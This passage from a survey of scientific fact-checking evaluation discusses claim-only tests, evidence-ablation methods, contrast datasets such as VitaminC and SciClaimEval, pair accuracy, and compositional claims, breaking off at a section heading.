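The two-stage design can miss distorted claims because it reads beyond the abstract only when the abstract seems to contain too little information, and a distorted claim often seems well supported by the abstract. The first stage would probably label "Treatment A is at least as effective as comparator B" as *supported*, and the system would never open the paper. Even in the second stage, a search for passages similar to the claim is likely to return the finding and miss the limitation.

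SCitance can't show how often this happens. Of its 656 claims, 251 are supported, 180 lack enough evidence and 225 are contradicted. GPT-3.5 wrote the contradicted claims by negating citation sentences. The rest are original citation sentences from scientific papers, which makes them more realistic than SciFact's rewritten claims. But the dataset has no category for claims that widen the population, turn a correlation into a cause or add certainty, so if some of the original sentences do this, their labels don't record it.

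The labels also depend on the abstracts, since annotators labeled a claim *supported* or *contradicted* only if they found enough evidence there. Most of the second stage's successes are therefore claims that a less cautious reader could have settled in the first stage. If the full text answers a question that the abstract leaves open, the benchmark counts the better-informed verdict as an error. This may explain some of the seven wrong verdicts.

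The dataset of Liu and colleagues contains claims that are too general, too specific or only partly supported, but it supplies the relevant passage with each one, so a model tested on it doesn't have to find a limitation elsewhere in the paper. Such errors are common enough to be worth testing. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical journals that found errors in 25.4% of quotations from other papers, with major errors in 11.9%. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, collected real examples by annotating citations to 100 highly cited biomedical papers. A fair comparison of abstracts and full texts would use real errors like these, with labels based on the whole paper.

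## Removing the evidence to see whether the verdict changes

The models that read MissciPlus's passages used the evidence but often drew the wrong conclusion from it. A verifier can also reach the right verdict without using the study.

A model can reach the right verdict without the evidence by relying on surface cues in the claim. Suppose annotators created most of a dataset's refuted claims by adding "not" to true ones. A classifier trained on these claims can learn that "not" means *refuted*, and it will score well on test claims by the same annotators, but the cue stops working when the claims come from somewhere else. A model can also answer from memory, using its parametric knowledge. This fails when a finding is new, or when the study shows less than the general fact the model remembers.

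An ordinary accuracy score doesn't reveal either shortcut. The simplest check is a claim-only test, in which the verifier receives the claim without the evidence. Researchers can train a classifier on claims and labels alone, which shows how well the wording predicts the label. They can also test a general language model that wasn't trained on the dataset, which mostly measures knowledge from the model's earlier training. The first test can also pick up such knowledge, because the classifier usually starts from a network pretrained on a lot of text, which may have included the claims.

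### What the claims in SciFact give away

Wadden and colleagues ran a claim-only test on SciFact and reported that the model "performs poorly". They concluded that writing the negated claims by hand had not introduced severe cues.

In *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022) trained a model on SciFact's claims without any evidence. It scored well above both random guessing and always choosing the most common label. When they trained it on automatically generated claims instead, it scored much closer to random.

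They had one model turn citation sentences into short claims. They then made refuted versions by replacing a term with a related one from a medical vocabulary, choosing the replacement that an entailment model scored as most contradictory. In one example, "prevents constitutive stimulation" became "accelerates constitutive stimulation".

Both models were tested on SciFact's claims, so the result shows only that training on the generated claims doesn't teach a model cues that work on SciFact. The generated claims could still contain other cues, which this comparison wouldn't detect. Wright and colleagues mention a difference between the two kinds of claims as a possible factor.

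Many of the generated labels are also doubtful. Annotators judged that only 15 of 100 generated negations were definitely false given the original claim, and that 75 might be true. *MultiVerS* (2021) gives an example from another automatic method, which changed "6 months" to "6 weeks" in "immunity is maintained at 6 months". The original implies the new version, so the supposed negation is true.

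Even so, a model trained on the generated claims together with abstracts reached a macro-F1 of 71 on SciFact, compared with 78 for one trained on SciFact itself. Wright and colleagues suggest that SciFact's cues may explain part of the gap.

### A classifier that only counts words

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran claim-only tests on four datasets. One of their classifiers has no prior knowledge of any kind. It counts the words in a claim, gives rare words more weight, and learns which words go with which label. Whatever it achieves above chance must come from the wording. The table shows its macro-F1:

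| Dataset | Claims | Random guessing | Word counts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Written by experts, checked against abstracts | 33.2 | 39.6 | 6.5 |
| AVeriTeC | From fact-checking websites, checked against web pages | 23.3 | 37.1 | 13.7 |
| Climate-FEVER | About climate, checked against Wikipedia | 21.8 | 36.8 | 15.0 |
| ClimateCheck | From social media, checked against abstracts | 32.8 | 59.5 | 26.7 |

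SciFact's claims reveal the least about their labels. The classifier's F1 was 0.63 for *not enough information*, compared with 0.36 for random guessing, but only 0.19 for *refuted*, where random guessing scored 0.31. The wording therefore helps to predict which claims have no evidence in their abstract, but not which claims an expert has negated. This could explain how Wadden and colleagues' negations can be free of severe cues while the claims still reveal their labels better than chance.

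On ClimateCheck, the word counter beat every system that received evidence, including the best of them, Llama 3.1 70B with retrieved abstracts, which had a macro-F1 of only 32. But the search that supplied those abstracts found just 6% of the relevant ones in its top five results. A model given five irrelevant abstracts would have been right to answer *not enough information*, but that answer would often have counted as wrong. When Usmanova and colleagues supplied the right evidence instead, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 15 percentage points on ClimateCheck and by 18 to 19 on SciFact.

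They also tested Claude Opus 4.8 using the same prompt at three levels of evidence. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, its accuracy was 81% with no evidence, 38% with retrieved passages and 87% with the right passages. On 55 ClimateCheck claims, the figures were 69%, 60% and 71%.

The drop to 38% shows that the passages influenced the model's verdicts, since it lost many correct answers when given poor ones. On ClimateCheck, however, the right evidence produced only one more correct verdict (39 instead of 38), so a verifier that read every abstract carefully could score almost the same there as one that read none.

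Smaller models show the same pattern on Climate-FEVER. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) asked five open models whether the dataset's claims were supported or refuted. Accuracy was 72% to 83% from the claim alone and 79% to 85% with the evidence. Some of the claim-only accuracy requires no knowledge, because the published precision and recall imply that one label covers about 72% of the claims. A program that always chose that label would match the weakest model's claim-only accuracy. On FEVEROUS, a dataset of Wikipedia claims with more balanced labels, the evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points.

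Calling a false claim false is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model biased toward answering "false" will do so by default. For this reason, *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) looked only at true claims, and counted a model as knowing one if it could judge the claim correctly and produce the underlying fact. The model passed both tests for 0.4% of claims. Memory therefore helps little with claims drawn from obscure data tables, unlike with the well-known claims that fact-checking websites cover.

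### Judging from memory and judging from a paper

Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues, in *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, measured both abilities on the same claims. Their dataset, MSVEC2, contains 138 scientific claims from fact-checking websites and science news, each with an abstract. Five models and 23 college students first judged whether each claim was true, using only what they knew. They then judged whether the abstract supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. The table gives results without worked examples in the prompt:

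| | Accuracy from knowledge | F1, supported | F1, refuted | F1, not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 71% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| o1 | 81% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The first column isn't directly comparable with the others because it has two possible answers instead of three, which makes guessing more successful. A rough correction is to measure how far each score gets from chance to 100%. GPT-4o's 90% in the first column covers 80% of that distance. When GPT-4o was given the abstract, its published results imply an accuracy of about 66%, which covers 49% of the distance. With the best worked examples, it covered 70% of the distance. By this measure, GPT-4o was better at recalling whether a claim is true than at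 reading what a paper says about it, while GPT-4 was about equally good at both.

The models probably had an advantage in the first task because their training data may have included the articles that the claims came from. All five models are now old.

MSVEC2 separates whether a claim is true from whether the abstract supports it better than most datasets do. It has 74 true claims but only 50 supporting abstracts, and 64 false claims but only 28 refuting ones. A model that correctly labeled every claim true or false without using the abstracts would therefore get at most 78 of 138 verdicts right (57%). GPT-4's accuracy of about 78% is well above this limit, so it must have used many of the abstracts. GPT-3.5's accuracy was about 57%. It identified 96% of the supporting abstracts, but only about half of its *supported* verdicts were correct.

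### Deleting the sentences a model cites

A claim-only test shows what a model could do without evidence, not whether it used the evidence when it had some. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test this more directly. Their method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, repeatedly removes the evidence that the model itself points to:

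1. Give the verifier the claim and a document with numbered sentences. It returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences it relied on.
2. Delete those sentences.
3. Ask for a verdict on the same claim, using the sentences that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Deng and colleagues did four rounds of deletion, because accuracy had leveled off by then.

Every claim in the test is originally labeled *supported* or *refuted*. An ideal verifier would give that label when it has the evidence and switch to *not enough information* when the evidence is removed. The scoring still counts the original label as correct after the removal, so low accuracy at that point is a good sign.

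Let *a₀* be the accuracy before any deletion, *aᵣ* the accuracy after round *r*, and *R* the last round. Suppose a verifier has accuracies of 0.80, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.40, so that *R* = 3:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate sensitivity (IS) | 1 − *a₁*/*a₀* | 1 − 0.56/0.80 = 0.30 |
| End-state retention (ER) | 1 − *a_R*/*a₀* | 1 − 0.40/0.80 = 0.50 |
| Ideal offset (IO) | 1 − (*a₁* + … + *a_R*)/*R* | 1 − (0.56 + 0.48 + 0.40)/3 = 0.52 |

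This verifier changes 30% of its correct verdicts after the first deletion and half of them by the end. Higher scores are better on all three measures, although the names "retention" and "offset" suggest otherwise.

Ideal offset is flawed because it doesn't account for starting accuracy. A verifier that was right 40% of the time and never changed a verdict would have an ideal offset of 0.60. That is better than the 0.52 in the example, although its other two scores would be zero.

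### How far the verdicts survived

Deng and colleagues used four datasets. SciFact and Check-COVID both contain scientific claims and scientific evidence, with Check-COVID pairing claims about COVID-19 with scientific and medical sources. FEVER and Climate-FEVER use Wikipedia. The table gives percentages for SciFact and FEVER, and its last two rows are for versions of Llama that the researchers trained further.

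| Verifier | SciFact accuracy | SciFact IS | SciFact ER | FEVER IS | FEVER ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4 | 62.8 | 99.1 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.4 | 76.3 | 97.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 76.3 | 73.6 | 99.8 | 67.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.7 | 47.7 | 93.3 | 43.8 | 67.9 |
| Llama, ordinary training | 90.0 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Llama, REAL training | 89.4 | 92.2 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 |

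On FEVER, Llama still gave about a third of its originally correct verdicts after four deletions. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, a Llama model could keep its verdict after the sentence saying so was deleted, and cite an unrelated sentence or no real sentence. That behavior can be explained by the model's memory but not by leftover evidence.

Deng and colleagues' conclusion that current models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence is stronger than their SciFact results support. GPT-4o-mini kept 37% of its correct verdicts after the first deletion but less than 1% after the fourth, and verdicts from memory should have lasted longer. Results on Check-COVID were similar, with end-state scores of 93% to nearly 100% for the four untrained models.

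The SciFact verdicts may have held for a round or two because other evidence remained. Of the 995 claim-abstract pairs with evidence in SciFact, 443 (45%) have at least two separate rationales, according to Wadden and colleagues. If the model cites one and the test deletes it, *supported* is still the right answer. Abstracts are also short, so four rounds of deletion may leave very little text to cite, which makes a high end-state score easy to reach.

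The researchers also compared which of a model's neurons were most active when it checked claims with evidence and when it used only its own knowledge. The two sets overlapped by 73%. They take the remainder as a sign that knowledge-based checking is partly a distinct process. But only one of the two prompts contained a document, which would produce some difference anyway.

The verdicts seem to change in an orderly way. Models rarely switched between *supported* and *refuted* (the highest rate was 3%, for Llama on SciFact), so accuracy fell mostly because they switched to *not enough information*.

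### Training a model to give up its verdict

Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL) uses deletion as a training method. Each training claim appears twice. With the full document, the model must return the correct label and the evidence. With the evidence deleted, it must return *not enough information* and cite nothing. If *c* is the claim, *S* the document, *l\** the correct label and *E\** the evidence, the training minimizes

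−log *P*(*l\**, *E\** | *c*, *S*) − log *P*(*not enough information*, no evidence | *c*, *S* without *E\**)

The first term is large when the model assigns a low probability to the correct answer, and the second is large when it assigns a low probability to abstaining after the evidence has been removed.

This test works only if the deletion removes all the evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to justify a label, but not every sentence that would. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other models search each document for evidence, and added the sentences that a majority chose to those the annotators had marked.

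Llama 3.1 8B was trained on FEVER alone and tested on the other datasets. On SciFact, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 89.4% and immediate sensitivity from 47.7% to 92.2%. The added evidence sentences mainly improved citation. Without them, 67.4% of SciFact claims received both a correct label and at least one correct evidence sentence, compared with 84.9% under the full method. A smaller Qwen model improved similarly.

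Ordinary training, which used only complete documents, gave an equally accurate model that kept about 90% of its correct SciFact verdicts after the first deletion. This may reflect a gap in its training rather than reliance on memory. The researchers had excluded claims labeled *not enough information*, so the model seems to have had no examples of the answer expected in the ablation test. Some of REAL's large advantage probably comes from teaching the model that this answer exists. A fairer comparison would add irrelevant documents labeled *not enough information* to ordinary training.

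REAL also reduced accuracy on Climate-FEVER to 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. This drop of roughly ten points may include correct answers that the model gave from memory and the evidence didn't justify, which REAL is meant to remove.

A more drastic approach is to train a model so that it memorizes few facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) does this by training on anonymized text. Without a source to read, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had 3.8% accuracy on one set of factual questions, compared with 40.3% for a normally trained version. With a source, such models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. However, these experiments tested question answering rather than fact-checking, and a verifier with so little knowledge might not recognize *Drosophila* as a fruit fly.

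### What a changed verdict can prove

A verdict may stay the same after the cited evidence is deleted because the model remembers the answer, because other evidence remains, or because the model cited the wrong sentence and the real evidence was never removed. Llama's citations on FEVER were correct only 56% of the time. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that leftover evidence makes it hard to tell whether the model is reading the evidence or recalling the answer.

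Running both tests on each claim would help explain why a verdict survives a deletion. If the model gives the same verdict with no document at all, it is probably relying on memory. If it answers *not enough information* without a document but keeps its verdict after one deletion, it is probably relying on the remaining text.

A changed verdict is easier to interpret than an unchanged one, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on the removed evidence. *MM-SCALE* (2026), which removes text or images from moral judgment tasks, warns that removal also makes the input unusual, and a model may react to that instead. This is probably a smaller problem in fact-checking, because a document with gaps is less unusual than a blank image.

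The more serious limitation is that a model can depend on a sentence and still misread it. Suppose a program answers *supported* whenever a sentence shares most of its words with the claim. For the claim that higher doses of drug X reduced pain in 40 older women with knee arthritis, it would cite the sentence saying that the women on higher doses reported less pain. If that sentence were deleted, the program would find no match and answer *not enough information*. The change shows that the verdict depended on the sentence, but the original verdict was still wrong, because the sentence reports a correlation and the claim states an effect.

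Deng and colleagues' version of Fact-Ablated Evaluation couldn't detect this error, because they left out claims like this one, whose correct verdict is *not enough information* even before any evidence is removed. REAL's training has the same gap, since its model learns to abstain when evidence is missing but not when relevant evidence is too weak.

Many of GPT-4's wrong verdicts on MissciPlus depended on the passages, so deleting the passages would have made the model more accurate. Researchers have to leave a passage in place and change what it says to find out whether a verifier understands it.

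## Changing the evidence while the claim stays the same

A contrast test pairs one claim with two nearly identical versions of its evidence, only one of which supports it. A verifier has to respond to the difference between them to get both verdicts right. Each claim appears once with each verdict, so a classifier that sees only the claims can do no better than chance. Unlike evidence ablation, the test always gives the verifier relevant text. A program that answers *supported* whenever a passage shares most of its words with the claim would therefore fail, because it would give both versions the same verdict.

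In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built VitaminC, an early dataset of this kind, from Wikipedia's edit history. When an editor updates a fact, the old and new sentences are almost the same but support different claims. One update changed the sales figure for Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the claim that Prius sold more than 5 million units went from refuted to supported. The annotators avoided copying exact figures into the claims where they could, so that the supporting sentence wouldn't share more words with the claim than the refuting sentence did.

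A classifier trained on FEVER was 95% accurate on the FEVER test set. When Schuster and colleagues gave it contrasting evidence for FEVER claims, it changed its verdict on only 56% of them. Adding VitaminC to its training data raised that share to 86%.

### SciClaimEval

In *SciClaimEval*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to tables and figures in 180 papers on machine learning, natural language processing and medicine. They extracted sentences from paragraphs that mention a table or figure, and 11 graduate students and researchers judged whether the table or figure clearly supported each sentence. If it did, they edited the table or figure so that it no longer supported the sentence.

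In tables, the annotators changed cell values, swapped row or column names, or added and removed rows and columns. In figures, they flipped graphs, swapped the labels in a legend or along an axis, or exchanged graphs from the same paper. They could also invent other edits, such as adding fake data points. The most common edits were changing cell values and swapping legend labels.

Most earlier datasets, including SciFact, create refuted claims by altering true ones. In SciClaimEval, every claim is a sentence from a published paper, and the refuted samples are created by altering the evidence instead. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 863 supported and 770 refuted samples. The other 93 supported claims have no refuted counterpart because the annotators found no edit that was both logical and challenging.

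To see how well people do, Ho and colleagues had two annotators judge each of 45 table samples and another two judge each of 35 figure samples. Their average macro-F1 was 87.9 for tables and 89.6 for figures. With so few samples, these scores could be off by several points. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the 11 models in the first experiments, scored 79.1 on the test set.

### Pair accuracy

A verifier that always answers *supported* judges one version of each pair correctly, so its accuracy is about 50%. Its pair accuracy, the share of claims judged correctly against both versions of the evidence, is 0%. Random guessing gets 25%, because both guesses have to be right. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), defined the same measure for language tasks in general and called it "contrast consistency".

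Accuracy limits how high or low pair accuracy can be, as Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, explain. Suppose a verifier judges 100 pairs and gets 86.5% of the 200 verdicts right, which leaves 27 errors. If each error falls in a different pair, 27 pairs fail and pair accuracy is 73%. If the errors come two to a pair, only about half as many pairs fail and pair accuracy is about 86.5%. If the errors are independent, it is 0.865 × 0.865, or about 75%. For an accuracy *a* of at least 50%:

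| Accuracy, *a* | Lowest pair accuracy, 2*a* − 1 | Independent errors, *a*² | Highest pair accuracy, *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 49% | 70% |
| 86.5% | 73% | 75% | 86.5% |

Pair accuracy is lowest when every failure comes from giving both versions the same verdict. LLaVA-v1.6 Mistral 7B, one of the models Ho and colleagues tested, came close to this. Its macro-F1 was 48.4, about what guessing would give, but its pair accuracy was only 1.8%. It used both labels, but it must have given the two versions of a claim the same one nearly every time, so its verdicts depended on the claim and hardly at all on the evidence.

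Pair accuracy is less informative for accurate systems. At 86.5% accuracy, a verifier whose errors all come from missing the edit would have a pair accuracy of 73%, and one with independent errors would have 75%, so it is hard to tell them apart by this measure.

### The shared task

Ho and colleagues also ran SciClaimEval as a shared task at NTCIR-19, an evaluation campaign in which research teams work on the same problems. Fourteen teams submitted 177 runs, and Ho and colleagues published the leaderboard in August 2026. Two systems tied for the best pair accuracy, 98.1%. One was SciTrue, from the University of Auckland and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The other, from the Bonn-Juelich Informatics team, included some human review.

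These scores don't measure what the task was meant to measure. The organizers wanted systems to judge each sample on its own, but the rules didn't forbid comparing samples. The six top-ranked systems used the fact that samples came in pairs, typically by labeling one version *supported* and the other *refuted*. TakasuLab's system, the best of those that judged each sample alone, had 86.5% accuracy and 73.8% pair accuracy.

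The two leading teams also measured how much the pairing helped on the development set, the part of the data with published labels. Without the pairing, SciTrue's pair accuracy fell from 95.7% to 74.4%, and Bonn-Juelich's from 94.3% to 82.7%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for checking a citation, because the checker has only one version of the study.

The human scores leave less room for improvement than Ho and colleagues imply when they conclude that the task is far from solved. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 86.3 for Claude Fable 5 when it judged each sample alone, with the tables supplied as text as well as images. The human average was about 88.6. If the humans' accuracy was about the same as their macro-F1, their pair accuracy would be between 77% and 89%, compared with 74.4% for Claude Fable 5.

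### Why choosing is easier than judging

The organizers hid which samples belonged together, but both versions in a pair came with the same claim, so Bao and colleagues could pair the samples by matching their claims. Their models scored how well each version supported the claim, from 0 to 1, and the system labeled the higher-scoring version *supported* and the other *refuted*. With three models combined, this comparison raised pair accuracy on the development set from 72.2% to 93.5%.

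Suppose a claim sounds plausible, and a model gives the original table a score of 0.8 and the altered one 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.5, it labels both *supported*. Another claim sounds unlikely, and the model gives its original table 0.4 and its altered one 0.2, so it labels both *refuted*. No single cutoff gives the right verdicts for both claims, but choosing the higher-scoring table in each pair as the supporting one does. Anything about the claim that raises or lowers both scores equally, such as its plausibility or vague wording, doesn't affect which score is higher.

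The published results fit this explanation. Without the pairing, the three-model system judged 253 of 352 pairs correctly and gave both versions the same verdict in 96, calling both *supported* in 65 and both *refuted* in 31. Comparing the two versions' scores corrected 80 of those 96 pairs, while the best possible cutoff would have raised pair accuracy by only half a point. So in most of these failures, the edit lowered the model's score, but not enough to change the verdict.

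Seeing both versions side by side also helps because the difference between them shows which detail to check. In the second part of the shared task, systems received both versions and had to pick the one that supported the claim. Claude Fable 5 was right 97.7% of the time on the development set. Guessing also does better on this task, since a random guess picks the right version half the time, while guessing on each version separately gets both right only a quarter of the time.

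Comparing versions introduces a new cue, their order. Nearly all the runs in the second part favored whichever version came first. Bao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 chose correctly 97% of the time when the supporting version came first and 82% when it came second. The development file always listed the supporting version first, so breaking ties in favor of the first version would raise a score without any reading. Contrast tests remove the cues in a claim's wording, but researchers still have to shuffle the versions and hide the pairing from the verifier.

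### Are the remaining errors detectable?

Bao and colleagues inspected about 28 pairs that their system got wrong even with the pairing. They attribute most of these errors to swapped legends or category labels. In a few other pairs, the gold label was doubtful. One edit, for example, only made a p-value more significant, so the claim still held. The organizers confirmed the three clearest of these cases. The remaining errors involved visible edits that the models should have detected, such as a swap of rows that changed which method was best.

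Bao and colleagues call the swapped legends and categories "visually undetectable" because the altered chart is consistent with itself. The verifier doesn't need to detect the alteration, since its task is only to compare the claim with the chart it receives. If the claim is that method A beats method B, and the swapped legend makes B the higher line, the chart contradicts the claim, and checking this doesn't require the original chart.

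Their own results also count against the description. When comparing the two versions, the system handled 88.9% of legend swaps and 80.4% of category swaps correctly. If the swaps were undetectable, it would have done no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The audit also covers only the errors that remained after the comparison. It doesn't explain the roughly 100 pairs that the same models got wrong when they judged each version alone, so it isn't evidence that better models would gain little on the realistic task.

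### Checking each part of a claim

In *SciLens*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to improve single judgments without using the pairing. Their system splits a claim into central parts, such as values, comparisons and rankings, and background parts, such as a proposed explanation. It then matches each central part to specific evidence. In a table, it finds the row, column and cell. In a figure, it identifies the panel, axis and legend entry the claim refers to before reading any values. The verdict is *supported* only if the evidence supports every central part.

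With Qwen3-VL-30B, this raised pair accuracy on the development set from 54.8% to 63.1%. For figures alone it rose from 38.8% to 54.3%. The table compares these results with those of SciTrue, which used stronger models and saw both versions:

| Edit | Pairs | Qwen3-VL-30B | With SciLens | SciTrue, using the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cell values | 183 | 62.8% | 69.9% | 96.7% |
| Swapped legend | 63 | 39.7% | 54.0% | 88.9% |
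| Swapped categories | 23 | 39.1% | 43.5% | 80.4% |
| Flipped graph | 20 | 35.0% | 70.0% | 92.5% |
| Swapped graphs | 10 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 100% |

The gain on legend swaps is more evidence that a verifier can detect them from one chart. But several of these groups are small, and the increase for swapped categories amounts to a single pair.

Wang and colleagues infer that the system became more sensitive to the evidence because pair accuracy rose by 8.3 points and macro-F1 by only 3.2. Much of the difference arises because both answers in a pair must be right for the pair to count. If accuracy rose from 76.0% to 79.2%, as macro-F1 did, and errors were independent, pair accuracy would rise from about 58% to 63%. The gain on tables may also come partly from the input, since SciLens received tables as text as well as images. That can't explain the larger gain on figures, although SciLens also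 used much more processing per sample than the single prompt it was compared with.

### Altering the claim instead

In *MUSCICLAIMS*, Lal, Kashi and colleagues (2025) took 505 claims from papers in physics, chemistry and biology and wrote a contradictory version of each, keeping the figure the same. They reversed a direction or comparison, changed a number, or broke the link between an observation and the conclusion drawn from it. They also paired each original claim with an unrelated figure from the same paper, which neither supports nor contradicts it.

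They then measured how often a model's verdict changed between the original and the altered claim. When the annotators had altered only the conclusion in a biology claim, GPT-4o changed its verdict for 30% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 50% and InternVL3-38B for 72%. Asking the models to reason first made little difference to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but reduced InternVL3's rate to 39%. The models also tended to answer *supported*. Without reasoning, GPT-4o correctly identified 93% of the supported claims but only 23% of the contradicted ones.

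These models are old, but the dataset is still in use. *ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used it with two labels, *supported* and *refuted*, and trained five open models to call tools that extract table rows, read charts and enlarge parts of a figure. All five were then more accurate than when they reasoned without tools.

A changed verdict is weaker evidence that a model read the figure here than in SciClaimEval, because the altered claim may sound less plausible, and a model could notice that without looking at the figure. The captions also provide much of the information needed to judge the claims. On the biology claims, InternVL3 had an F1 of 0.74 with the figure and caption, and 0.64 with the caption alone.

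A model that can handle altered claims may still fail when the evidence is altered instead. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on claims whose numbers they had changed, and it reached 97.5% accuracy on such claims. They then tested it on 5,227 pairs from VitaminC in which only a number in the evidence differs. Pair accuracy fell from 84.3% for the original model to 54.5% for the trained one.

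The trained model had learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. This shortcut worked in training because the false claims usually contained a number far from the one in the evidence. Training on both kinds of change removed the problem, and the model reached 97.2% pair accuracy on VitaminC and 98.2% accuracy on the altered claims.

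### Whether swapped cells resemble real distortion

Some real errors look like SciClaimEval's edits. A writer can read a value from the wrong column or confuse two lines in a chart, and a verifier that can't match a number to its row won't catch the mistake. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that most mismatches in their dataset are fairly easy for people to spot, and that nobody knows how common such mismatches are in scientific writing.

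Most of the distortions covered so far, by contrast, leave the study's result intact but claim too much from it. The right verdict for them is *not enough information*, a label SciClaimEval doesn't have. The annotators also excluded claims with subjective terms such as "large margin" because the evidence couldn't settle them. This made the labels more reliable, but it removed many of the sentences in which researchers might overstate the strength of a result.

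Altering a figure also makes it conflict with the paper's text, which seldom happens in real papers. When Bao and colleagues gave their system passages from the paper for claims that needed context, pair accuracy on those claims fell from 92.2% to 84.3%. The text still described the original figure, which made the altered version look correct. In an ordinary paper, a verifier might use the surrounding text to find out who took part in the study and how the researchers ran it.

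A contrast test for distortion could change the study's design and keep its result. Take the claim that higher doses of drug X reduced pain in 40 older women with knee arthritis. In one version of the study, researchers assign the doses at random, and in the other, the women's doctors choose them. The women on higher doses report the same reduction in pain in both versions, but only the randomized trial supports the claim. A verifier that used only the result would label both versions *supported* and fail the pair.

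## Claims that are right on the main point and wrong on a detail

A claim often has several parts, and a study can support only some of them. When Zhang and colleagues had models back up clinical claims with exact quotes, most models' quotes supported the vast majority of their claims at least in part. But the share of claims with full support ranged from 33.8% to 79.0% across models.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Verification Fails* that language models tend to check the most prominent part of a claim and neglect the others. They also argue that ordinary test sets can't reveal this tendency and that better instructions can't correct it.

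### Three rules for accepting a claim

A verifier following the closed-world rule accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, while one following the open-world rule accepts a claim unless the evidence contradicts it. Liu and colleagues describe a shortcut they call salient-constraint checking, in which the verifier checks only the most prominent part of a claim and accepts the whole claim if the evidence supports that part. That part is usually the main statement, which a reader can check against a single sentence, table cell or point on a chart.

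*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* justifies its labels on the grounds that the closed-world rule puts the burden of proof on the claim. A rejection under this rule can mean either *refuted* or *not enough information*.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a breast cancer trial open only to Japanese women with confirmed invasive cancer, a tumor larger than 2 cm, a positive test for the protein HER2 and no earlier treatment. The table applies the three rules to four claims about this trial. The first and third claims are shortened from the paper, and the other two are invented.

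| Claim | Closed-world rule | Open-world rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients need a tumor larger than 2 cm. | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Patients need a tumor smaller than 2 cm. | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Women with a tumor larger than 2 cm are eligible regardless of their geographic or ethnic background. | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Patients need a tumor larger than 2 cm and healthy kidneys. | Reject | Accept | Accept |

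Ordinary test sets contain true claims and claims with one prominent error, such as a changed number, a reversed trend or a swapped name. All three rules give the right verdict on both kinds, so a high score doesn't show which rule a model follows. The claim about ethnic background reveals the shortcut because its main point is right but a detail is wrong.

However, that claim doesn't distinguish the closed-world rule from the open-world rule, because the entry criteria contradict it. Distinguishing them requires a claim that goes beyond the evidence without contradicting it, like the one about kidneys.

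### How the hard claims are built

Liu and colleagues call a claim *compositionally infeasible* if the evidence supports its most prominent part but contradicts another part. To create such claims, they started with true claims from existing test sets and had GPT-5-mini build a graph of statements for each one, in three layers:

1. Five observations, each stated directly in the evidence.
2. Three context statements, each combining at least two observations.
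3. Three interpretations, each combining at least two context statements.

GPT-5-mini then corrupted one context statement or interpretation, for example by swapping or widening its scope, and wrote a false claim that followed from the corrupted version. It left the observations unchanged. In the trial example, it changed the statement that only Japanese women with invasive breast cancer could join to say that women of any nationality could.

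Many of the hard claims are also specificity mismatches. In one chart, a model was about 0.15 points ahead of a baseline at one noise level, but the hard claim was that it had this lead at most noise levels. In a table, one configuration of a method had the highest accuracy, but the hard claim was that every configuration of that method had the best results.

GPT-5-mini's instructions ruled out claims that a single sentence could refute. The trial example breaks this rule, because "only Japanese women are eligible" refutes the claim by itself. A verifier could therefore fail on the hard claims by overlooking a detail or by failing to combine several facts.

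One of the researchers checked every claim and discarded those that were ambiguous or accidentally true. This left 203 of 242 claims about trial reports, 200 of 230 about tables and 180 of 213 about charts. The researcher could see which statement GPT-5-mini had corrupted, which makes it easier to agree that a claim is false. A second reader who saw only the claim and the evidence might have found more ambiguous cases.

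### How much accuracy fell

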